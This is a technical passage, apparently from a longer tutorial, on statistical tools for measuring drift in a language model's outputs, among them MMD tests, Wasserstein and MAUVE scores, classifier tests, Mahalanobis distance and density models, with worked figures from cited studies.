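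To decide whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, the lab can run a permutation test. It pools all the texts, shuffles the labels "old" and "new", and recomputes the MMD. It repeats this $B$ times and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

If the two sources are the same, the real labeling is as likely as any shuffled one. As *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains, this makes the false alarm rate exact. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

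The shuffles have to match how the lab collected the data. If both models answered the same prompts, the lab should randomly choose whether to swap the two responses to each prompt, instead of shuffling the whole pool. If it sampled several responses per prompt, it should move them together, because they are not independent.

Gretton and colleagues also derive a threshold that needs no shuffling and holds for any pair of distributions. With a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 texts on each side, the threshold is a squared MMD of about 0.024 at the 5% level. This is very conservative because it has to cover the worst case, so the permutation test can usually detect much smaller differences.

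### Choosing the width

A very small width makes every text similar only to itself, so all three averages are close to zero. With a very large width, the Gaussian kernel is approximately $1 - \|x-y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The squared MMD is then approximately the squared distance between the means divided by $\sigma^2$, so it is little more than a comparison of means.

The most common way to choose the kernel width $\sigma$ is the median rule, which sets it to the median distance between pairs of texts. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, call this a heuristic with no theory of when it works. In their simulations with Gaussian data, it gave the highest power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. With Laplace data and a Laplace kernel, much larger widths gave higher power.

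*Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that the test's power does not depend on the kernel's width once the width exceeds the median distance. This makes sense for a shift in the mean, because a wider kernel shrinks the discrepancy between the real samples and the discrepancies between shuffled samples by the same factor. But a lab looking for a loss of diversity or a new mixture of formats should not rely on this finding, because a wide kernel nearly removes those differences.

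The median rule has another drawback for tracking drift over a training run. If the lab recomputes the median at each checkpoint, the width grows as the new model moves away, which hides part of the movement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, avoid this by setting the width to half the median distance in a separate collection of real texts and keeping it fixed for every system they compare.

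### High dimensions

Gretton and colleagues report that MMD works well on data with many dimensions and few samples, and the estimate's error has a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension. Reddi and colleagues argue that people have drawn the wrong conclusion from this. The MMD between two distributions can shrink as the dimension grows, so even a small error can be too large to detect the difference.

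Whether power falls with dimension depends on how the difference between the distributions changes as coordinates are added. For example, two Gaussian clouds might both have variance one, with the first centered at the origin. If the second is centered at (1, 1, …, 1), every new coordinate adds evidence, and the KL divergence grows in proportion to the dimension. In one such simulation by Gretton and colleagues, power barely fell. If the second is centered at (1, 0, …, 0), new coordinates add only noise and the KL divergence stays constant. Reddi and colleagues consider this the fair comparison, and in their simulations power fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried.

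With a linear kernel, shifting one coordinate by one standard deviation gives a squared MMD of 1, regardless of the number of coordinates $d$. With $n$ texts on each side and no shift, the unbiased estimate varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8d}/n$. For 200 texts on each side, that is 0.06 with 16 coordinates and 0.91 with 4,096, so a shift that is obvious in the smaller space is nearly undetectable in the larger one.

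More data can make up for the lost power. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) shows that, with a Gaussian kernel and a constant ratio of shift to noise, the linear-time test's power approaches one as long as the number of samples grows faster than the dimension. The quadratic version uses the same texts more efficiently. It isn't clear which simulation is closer to a language model after training. A change of style that moves many coordinates at once would resemble the easy case, while a single new habit could resemble the hard one.

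### Large samples and small effects

With enough texts, a permutation test will detect almost any difference. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest detectable MMD shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so a test with 100 times as many texts can detect an MMD a tenth as large. Even one training step slightly changes a language model's distribution. The hypothesis that the distributions before and after are identical is therefore false, and a tiny p-value may mostly reflect the number of texts the lab sampled.

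The lab should therefore report the MMD itself, alongside the MMD between two random halves of the labeled set. It can also run an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the distributions differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence that they are closer than that. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops kernel-based tests of this kind. The margin is hard to choose because the MMD has no natural unit and the lab would need to know how much drift its judge can tolerate.

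A small MMD can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new model's responses come from a faulty distribution $R$ and the rest are unchanged. Jiang and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R\big) = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD never exceeds 2, and a fault's contribution scales with the square of its frequency, so a fault in 1% of responses contributes at most 0.0002. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 responses will also be missing from a sample of 512 about 60% of the time. A lab worried about a particular rare fault should count it directly.

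### Learning the kernel

The lab can choose the kernel that best separates the two samples instead of using the median rule. It splits the data in half and uses the first half to find the kernel width, or the weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, with the highest estimated power. It then runs the permutation test on the second half with that kernel fixed. Without the split, the lab would test the kernel on the same texts it was chosen to separate, and the p-value would be too small. Gretton and colleagues used this approach in later work with weighted sums of Gaussian kernels.

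A more flexible version first passes the vectors through a small neural network trained to maximize the test's power. This can help with high-dimensional vectors, because the network can learn to ignore thousands of coordinates that contain only noise. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes a simpler method that combines the MMDs from several kernels into one statistic that accounts for their correlations, so the lab does not have to choose a single kernel width.

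Learned kernels are better for detecting drift than for measuring it. If the lab trains a new kernel at each checkpoint, the MMD values are on different scales, so 0.2 at one checkpoint can't be compared with 0.3 at the next. To follow drift over time, the lab has to keep the kernel fixed, but a fixed kernel may be insensitive to a kind of drift that appears later.

### Fréchet and Wasserstein distances

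The Fréchet distance treats each sample as if it came from a Gaussian distribution. It compares the two means $\mu$ and the two covariances $\Sigma$:

$$d^2 = \|\mu_L - \mu_N\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_L + \Sigma_N - 2(\Sigma_L\Sigma_N)^{1/2}\right).$$

In one dimension, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. It equals 1 in the earlier example, where both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0. The distance detects a loss of spread, which a comparison of means misses. But it is zero between $P$, which has two separate clusters, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

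The Fréchet distance also needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 1,000 texts on each side and coordinates of variance one, the term for the means alone averages about 8.2 when there is no shift, the square of the 2.9 computed earlier for random halves. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) note in *SOL* that researchers on image generation have long known that the Fréchet distance is biased in small samples. Fréchet distances computed from different numbers of texts are therefore not comparable.

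The Wasserstein distance makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It measures the least movement needed to turn one sample into the other, usually as the average squared distance the points travel. On a line, sorting both samples and matching their points in order gives this minimum. In the example, every point of $P$ moves a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. Unlike the Gaussian MMD, it keeps growing as the samples move further apart.

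Points in many dimensions have no order to sort by, and finding the optimal transport plan takes a lot of computation. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this by projecting both samples onto a random direction, sorting the projections and computing the one-dimensional distance. It then averages the squared distances over many directions. On average, a projection keeps only $1/d$ of the squared length of a mean shift in $d$ dimensions, so Kornhardt and colleagues multiply their distance by $\sqrt{d}$.

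The SOL distance slices twice so that it can use every token vector in a text instead of one pooled vector. For each random direction, it projects all of a text's token vectors, sorts the projected values, and combines them into one number using random weights. It then sorts the numbers within each collection and compares the two sorted lists. With equal weights, each text's number is the projection of its mean-pooled vector, so mean pooling is a special case.

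The extra detail helps, but only modestly. Kornhardt and colleagues damaged texts in ten ways and divided each distance by its value for undamaged text. SOL was more sensitive than the mean-pooled version to nine kinds of damage, and the two were nearly equal for the tenth, a form of repetition. Shuffling selected words raised SOL to 15.75 times its undamaged value and the mean-pooled version to 10.66 times. A lab that already has mean-pooled vectors can start with those and still detect most of this damage.

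### MAUVE

Yu and colleagues compared cluster shares in their study of code reviewers and found a change that average cosines had missed. MAUVE, a score often used to compare generated text with human text, also compares cluster shares. It pools the vectors from both samples, clusters them with k-means, and computes the share of each sample that falls in each cluster.

Let $p$ be the cluster shares of the reference texts, $q$ those of the generated texts, and $r_\lambda = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ a mixture of the two. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points

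$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q \| r_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(p \| r_\lambda)}\big)$$

trace a curve, where $c$ is a fixed constant. The first coordinate falls when the model writes texts that are rare in the reference, and the second falls when it leaves out texts that are common there. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It is 1 for identical shares and close to 0 for samples that share no clusters, so a high score means little drift.

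The MAUVE score depends heavily on the number of clusters. Jiang and colleagues took 64 texts, repeated each one eight times and compared the repeated texts with real text. The score was 0.68 with 16 clusters, 0.20 with 32 and 0.02 with 64. Two sets of real text scored between 0.93 and 0.995 over the same range. Software often sets the number of clusters to a tenth of the number of texts, so a change in sample size alone can change the score.

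MAUVE normally uses last-token pooling, which makes it sensitive to how texts end. Kornhardt and colleagues compared two sizes of a language model called ELF and found that cutting the last eight tokens from every text reduced the gap between their MAUVE scores from 0.168 to 0.024. The cut also reduced the share of the larger model's texts ending with a full stop from 54.1% to 2.7%. Mean pooling removes this problem but makes the score sensitive to meaningless tokens repeated throughout a text. When they inserted a meaningless marker once for every ten words, the mean-pooled score fell from 0.97 to 0.06, so further insertions could hardly lower it.

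### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

A lab can also train a classifier on part of the data to tell old summaries from new ones, and measure its error rate $\varepsilon$ on the rest. If the two sources are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing. With 1,000 held-out texts, half from each source, chance produces an accuracy above about 52.6% only 5% of the time. This is the classifier two-sample test. Researchers on domain adaptation, which studies how to transfer a model from one kind of data to another, turn the error rate into a distance called the proxy A-distance:

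$$d_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate, the proxy A-distance is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier guesses at random and 2 when it makes no mistakes. If the classifier outputs +1 for "old" and −1 for "new", this distance equals the difference between the classifier's average outputs on the two samples. It is therefore a difference in means, like the MMD, but it uses classifiers instead of smooth functions.

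The classifier has the advantage of learning which features matter, as a learned kernel does. But the proxy A-distance stops rising once the samples are easy to separate, which can happen very early for text from a language model. In the earlier example, a tenth of the old summaries and nine tenths of the new ones open with "The author". A classifier that uses only the opening has an error rate of 10%, which gives a distance of 1.6 out of a possible 2, even if the summaries are otherwise the same. A few more differences of this kind would bring the distance close to 2, and it would stay there however far the model drifted afterwards.

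A weaker classifier, such as a linear one on a few features, saturates at a larger shift. With a stronger classifier, the proxy A-distance is most useful for small shifts, or for finding out what changed by examining which features the classifier relies on.

### Tests on damaged text

Two studies from late 2026 tested these distances on texts with known faults, to find better ways to evaluate diffusion language models, which produce a whole text by gradually removing noise. Researchers often score these models by generative perplexity, which measures how unpredictable their text is to an outside model such as GPT-2-large. Lower values count as better. Researchers usually also report token entropy, which measures how varied the words are within each text.

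Jiang and colleagues built faulty collections of 1,024 texts from OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and compared each with a separate set of 1,024 real texts. Their kernel distance is an unbiased estimate of squared MMD. They represent each text by the distribution of its token vectors along 128 random directions, together with the vector of its last token.

| Collection | Perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE | Kernel distance |
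|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.91 | 5.436 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One text copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.735 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.242 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Each text repeats its own opening passage | 4.62 | 5.263 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.584 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixture of repeated and joined texts | 11.37 | 5.441 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

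Every faulty collection has a better perplexity than real text. The one made of identical copies also has higher token entropy, so it beats real text on both conventional scores. This is possible because perplexity and entropy are averages of scores for single texts and don't compare texts with each other. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for texts of equal length, a model that produces only three different texts can match any pair of perplexity and entropy values. A reward model's average score has the same weakness, because it would be high even if the new model gave the same highly rated answer to every prompt.

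MAUVE and the kernel distance both detect all five faults, but they rank the last two in opposite orders. The mixture's faults seem to partly cancel in the kernel distance. About 40% of the mixture is repetitive texts, which by the $\varepsilon^2$ rule would contribute about $0.4^2 \times 0.246 \approx 0.039$ if the rest were real text. The whole mixture scores only 0.029, so the joined texts probably shift the average in a partly opposite direction. Even a distance that compares whole distributions can understate drift when two faults offset each other.

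Perplexity is better at detecting local damage. In a separate test with shorter texts, Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of every text with tokens from another text. Perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2, while MAUVE only fell from 0.960 to 0.958. Reordering four blocks of each text had a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues did not report the kernel distance for these cases. Perplexity takes little compute, so it makes sense to track it alongside a distance between samples.

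The measures also disagree on real systems. Of the models that Jiang and colleagues compared, ELF had the lowest perplexity, at 7.30, about half that of real text. It also had the worst MAUVE score by a wide margin, at 0.006. FLM had the worst kernel distance, at 0.173, compared with 0.088 for ELF.

Kornhardt and colleagues ran a similar test of collapse with the sliced Wasserstein distance. They took 3,000 real texts and replaced a growing share of them with copies of a single one. Token entropy stayed at about 5.437 and perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while SOL rose sharply. In another test, they started with an equal mixture of world news and sports articles and either removed the sports articles or added two new topics. SOL increased steadily in both cases.

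They also compared SOL with human judgments of eight GPT-2 configurations. With GPT-2-large vectors, its rank correlation with how human-like people found the texts was 0.881, against 0.857 for MAUVE, a difference equivalent to swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking. With vectors from Dream-7B, a newer model, SOL's advantage was larger, at 0.952 against 0.881. Each correlation is a cautious estimate, the lowest over a range of plausible scores, but eight systems are too few to establish which measure is better in general.

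These tests show that distances between samples can detect gross failures that perplexity misses. They are less informative about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a new model may drift a long way and still write fluent, varied text. Each paper also introduces the distance that performs well in its tests, and the people who designed that distance chose many of the faults it was tested on.

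Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words in each text and measured how much the squared distance rose above its value for undamaged text. It rose by 46% with GPT-2-large vectors, but by only 2% to 6% with three embedding models trained for semantic similarity. These models are usually the better choice for cosine similarity because they are trained to ignore small differences in wording. If the lab wants to detect small flaws in the writing itself, the hidden states of an ordinary language model are more sensitive.

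## Density estimates and Mahalanobis distance

The distances in the previous section compare whole samples. To check whether a single summary is unusual, the lab can fit a density model to the labeled vectors. The model gives each new vector a density, which is high where labeled vectors are common and low where they are rare. The lab then flags the summaries whose vectors have the lowest density.

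### A single Gaussian

The simplest density model is one Gaussian with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the labeled vectors. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D^2(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Only $D^2$ depends on $x$, so ranking summaries by density is the same as ranking them by $D$, the Mahalanobis distance. It is the length of the vector after whitening, and it splits into a sum over the directions of variance:

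$$D^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $l_i$ is the displacement from the mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. If labeled summaries have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a summary 10 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

If the labeled vectors follow this Gaussian, $D^2$ is a sum of $d$ independent squared standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The lab can use this distribution to test whether a text's $D^2$ is unusually high for the labeled source. With 100 coordinates, only 1% of texts from that source should have a $D^2$ above 135.8. With 4,096 coordinates, the cutoff is about 4,310.

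The chi-squared cutoff is badly wrong when the lab estimates the covariance from too few texts. With 10,000 Gaussian vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the vectors used for the fit have an average $D^2$ of about 4,096, as expected. But new vectors from the same source average about 6,940, because the estimated covariance is too small in some directions by chance. The test would flag nearly every new text even if there were no shift. The lab should set aside some labeled texts before fitting and use the 99th percentile of their $D^2$ as the cutoff. This also works when the vectors are not Gaussian.

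### Fewer texts than coordinates

A sample of 1,000 summaries is too small to compute $D^2$. A covariance estimated from $n$ texts has positive variance in at most $n-1$ directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the formula for $D^2$ divides by zero. Almost any new summary differs from the mean in some of those directions, so its distance would be infinite.

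Shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimated covariance $S$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\bar{s}^2 I,$$

where $\bar{s}^2$ is the average variance over all directions. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each empty direction gets a tenth of the average variance. At $\alpha = 1$, the Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary Euclidean distance up to scale. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, though this value isn't necessarily the best one for detecting new text.

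The lab can also project the vectors onto the few hundred directions of greatest variance and fit the Gaussian there. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), projects hidden states this way and then applies shrinkage. A detector that uses projection misses anything new in the discarded directions.

A third option is to keep only the variance of each coordinate. This requires far fewer texts than estimating the full covariance matrix, but it ignores correlations. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A text at (1, −1) is unusual because the two almost always rise and fall together. Its $D^2$ is 200, but the diagonal version gives it a score of 2. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the diagonal version on the change in the hidden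 state from one layer to the next, which has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3-8B. It uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage only later, to combine the layers' scores.

### Do the low-variance directions help?

Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight, including thousands in which the labeled texts barely vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that such low-variance directions contributed most to detection. They used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, to detect images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The nine directions of greatest variance were enough to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the 503 were better for detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94, as high as all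 512 together, compared with 0.88 for the top nine.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite on a harder problem. They tried to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of photographs but of different objects. The two collections differed in the top 120 directions and looked the same in the rest, and random variation in those remaining directions obscured the difference. The AUROC was only 0.75. House numbers are a different kind of picture, so they break many small regularities of the photographs that new objects leave intact.

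The new model started as a copy of the one that wrote the labeled summaries, so the shift in its summaries is probably more like the shift from familiar objects to a new kind of object than the shift from objects to house numbers. A shift of five standard deviations in a single direction would be obvious along that direction. In 4,096 dimensions, however, it raises $D^2$ by only 25 on average, while $D^2$ has a standard deviation of about 90 across texts. The resulting AUROC is about 0.58, barely above chance.

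The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues propose, subtracts out the directions that contain no useful signal. It needs labeled data in classes, such as topics. The lab fits one Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance, and a background Gaussian to all the data together. The score is

$$\min_k \big(D_k^2(x) - D_0^2(x)\big),$$

where $D_k$ is the distance to class $k$ and $D_0$ the distance to the background. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. Up to constants, the score is the log ratio of two densities. A lab without classes could treat the labeled set as one class and fit the background to a general corpus.

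Ren and colleagues tested both distances before and after fine-tuning the encoder to classify the familiar data. CLINC consists of requests to a digital assistant, some of them on topics the assistant doesn't support. The task in the genomics test is to determine whether a DNA sequence comes from an unfamiliar kind of bacteria.

| Test and encoder | Plain, before | Relative, before | Plain, after | Relative, after |
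|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ViT | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CLINC requests, BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Genomics, BERT | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The relative distance did much better than the plain distance with the original encoders. After fine-tuning, its advantage disappeared except in genomics, probably because fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation. Reward models are fine-tuned encoders too, but training on preferences may leave more of that variation than training on classes. The plain distance was less stable. As a genomics network trained from scratch became more accurate, the AUROC of its plain Mahalanobis distance rose to 0.66 and then fell to 0.53. A detector tuned on one checkpoint of a reward model may therefore do worse on the next.

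### Neighbors, mixtures and flows

A single Gaussian also fails when the labeled summaries form clusters. In the earlier example, single sentences are at (1, 0) and bulleted lists are at (0, 1). Hybrids never occur in the labeled set, but they are exactly at the mean, so their Mahalanobis distance is 0, while every labeled summary has a distance of 1. The Gaussian therefore ranks hybrids as the most normal format.

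Nearest-neighbor distance measures how far a new vector is from the $k$-th closest labeled vector. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it requires storing every labeled vector and searching through them. A variant called the local outlier factor accounts for dense and sparse regions by comparing a vector's distance to its neighbors with those neighbors' distances to their own neighbors.

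A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance and weight, so it could give each format its own cluster. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on every labeled vector. The witness function of the MMD is, up to scale, the difference between two such estimates.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns each vector $x$ into another vector $z$ of the same length, in a way that can be undone. Training adjusts the network so that the labeled vectors come out looking like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density then follows from

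$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(z; 0, I) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around $x$. If the network is a single linear map, the best flow whitens the data and gives the Gaussian above, so flows generalize the Mahalanobis distance to curved shapes.

For 100,000 labeled vectors of 4,096 coordinates, with full covariance matrices, the costs are roughly as follows.

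| Method | Inputs | Score of a new vector | Numbers to store | Multiplications per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | labeled vectors | $D^2$ | 8 million | 17 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | labeled vectors, plus classes or a background sample | difference of two $D^2$ | 17 million | 34 million |
| Nearest neighbors | labeled vectors and $k$ | distance to the $k$-th neighbor | 410 million | 410 million |
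| Mixture of ten Gaussians | labeled vectors and the number of clusters | log density | 84 million | 170 million |
| Normalizing flow | labeled vectors and a network to train | log density | the network's weights | one pass through the network |

A lab that already runs a language model on every text has enough compute for all of these. The compute needed to score a text with the flow does not grow with the labeled set, an advantage noted in *3D Anomaly Detection for Sensor-Based Industrial Inspection*, a survey of factory inspection. The survey adds that setting a threshold for a target false alarm rate is no easier with an exact likelihood than with any other score.

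More flexible models have not been reliably better. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) fitted several density models to an image classifier's features. In its harder tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance averaged an AUROC of 0.69, a mixture 0.63 and a kernel density estimate 0.60, while nearest neighbors reached 0.91. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects when a robot is about to fail at a task, compared Mahalanobis distance with a learned flow on the robot model's features. It recommends Mahalanobis distance as the default because it needs no extra training and is much simpler to implement.

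### The most likely point almost never occurs

In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 coordinates, a sample's squared distance from the center has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45, so nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. The density at the center is $e^{500}$ times the density on that sphere, but samples almost never fall near the center because there is so little volume there. The probability of a region is its average density times its volume, and a ball of half the radius has only $2^{-1000}$ of the volume. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence contains about 600 heads.

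A one-sided test flags only large values of $D^2$, so it misses outputs that have collapsed toward the mean. If every summary by the new model moved halfway to the center, $D^2$ would average about 250 and the test would flag none of them. Reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less diverse, so a lab could easily encounter a milder version of this collapse.

Nearest-neighbor distance has the same weakness. Among 10,000 samples from this Gaussian, a typical new sample is about 41 from its closest neighbor, while the center is about 29 from its closest neighbor. Real representations vary in fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but a bland summary near the middle of the labeled set can still look safer than an ordinary one.

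An easy fix is to flag values of $D^2$ that are too low as well as too high. For groups of texts, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose checking whether the average log density is close to its usual value:

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i) + H\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the familiar data. They set the cutoff from the likelihoods that the model gives to real data. Averaging makes the test sensitive. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the average $D^2$ of 100 samples varies by only 4.5, so even a 2% drop in variance in every direction would shift it by more than four standard errors.

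But different changes can cancel in the average $D^2$. If the new model's variance falls by a quarter in every direction, the average drops from 1,000 to 750, and a shift of the mean that adds 250 brings it back to 1,000. A hundred copies of one summary with a typical $D^2$ would also pass a typicality test, so the test does not replace comparing samples with MMD.

### When unfamiliar data look more likely

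Density models drew wide attention for a much worse failure. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. In a more recent replication, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.03, which means that a house number got a higher likelihood than a photograph about 97% of the time.

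Part of the explanation is entropy. Let $P$ be the familiar data, $Q$ the unfamiliar data and $p_\theta$ the fitted model. Kim and Yoon start from a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Even with a perfect model, for which $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)$ is zero, the familiar data get a lower average log-likelihood than data from $Q$ if the entropy of $P$ exceeds that of $Q$ by more than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)$. For example, let $P$ be a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and $Q$ the same Gaussian with half the standard deviation, which is the same collapse toward the center as before. The KL term is 318 nats and $Q$'s entropy is 693 nats lower than $P$'s, so the average log-likelihood of data from $Q$ is 375 nats higher.

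Low-variance directions make the problem worse. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the differences between them have a small variance and strongly affect the density. A smooth picture of a house number has even smaller differences, which raises its likelihood regardless of its content. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models had learned such low-level statistics instead of the content of the images. They also showed that one type of flow would produce the CIFAR-10 result whatever parameter values it learned. In text, common phrases and regular formatting might have a similar effect, and a model can produce them more consistently than people do.

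### Repairs and their results

Kim and Yoon's repair raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs. It uses a separate pretrained encoder to measure each image's highest cosine similarity to any familiar image, and adds more noise when this similarity is lower. The flow then scores the noisy image. Kim and Yoon compared this repair with several earlier ones on ten pairs of data sets, four of which are shown here. CelebA contains faces, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains clothes.

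| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | FashionMNIST / MNIST | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Typicality by radius | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Typicality by entropy | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Similarity-scaled noise | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

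The first data set in each pair is the familiar one. Typicality and likelihood ratios fix the well-known failure of plain likelihood but do badly on other pairs, sometimes where plain likelihood had worked. Scaled noise works on all four pairs, but so does the similarity alone, which is a nearest-neighbor score and requires no flow. The flow scored 0.99 on the first pair even when its input was only noise scaled by the similarity, without the image. Kim and Yoon do show that the flow can help when the similarity is less informative. With artificial similarities that reached only 0.76 alone, their method reached 0.78 to 0.82. For a lab that already has a good encoder, nearest neighbors is the simpler choice.

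Likelihood ratios have the further weakness of depending on a background model, whose density they divide by and which is meant to capture low-level statistics but may do so poorly. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested one such ratio on house numbers of varying brightness. Its AUROC fell from 0.995 for the darkest images to 0.312 for the brightest.

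Another repair is to estimate the density of an encoder's features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, from which one can also compute a likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.93, so the paradox largely disappeared. But on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the better of its two likelihood scores averaged only 0.59 in the harder tests, compared with 0.71 for a diagonal Gaussian and 0.83 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for so many classes. The diffusion model took about 19 hours to train on a GPU, while the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

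The paradox also occurs outside images. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a speech-generating flow to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of children. Likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.64, and a likelihood ratio reached 0.67. Correcting for the typical radius gave 0.58. A score for how straight each sound's path through the flow was reached 0.74, and a method built on speech recognition reached 0.92. Mispronunciations are subtle, so this test is closer to detecting a language model's drift than tests that use images of house numbers.

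### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that these problems would remain even with infinite data and an exact density. They begin with the definition of an outlier. For a standard normal variable, a region that contains 95% of the probability could leave out the two tails beyond ±1.96 or the narrow strip between −0.063 and 0.063. Probability alone doesn't determine which 5% counts as outliers, and low density is only one way to choose.

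They then propose the principle that if two sets of coordinates contain exactly the same information about a text, a perfect detector should flag the same texts in both. Density breaks this principle because it is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates can change volumes. For example, they replace the first coordinate with its percentile, the second with its percentile given the first, and so on. The new coordinates lose no information, but the density is now 1 everywhere, so every text counts as equally normal. They also construct coordinates in which the densities follow any chosen ranking, including the reverse of the original.

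Nobody would choose such coordinates on purpose, and density scores can still work in practice. But their success depends partly on the coordinates, and so on how the encoder was trained. The lab cannot count on an encoder trained for one purpose to place new failures in regions of low density.

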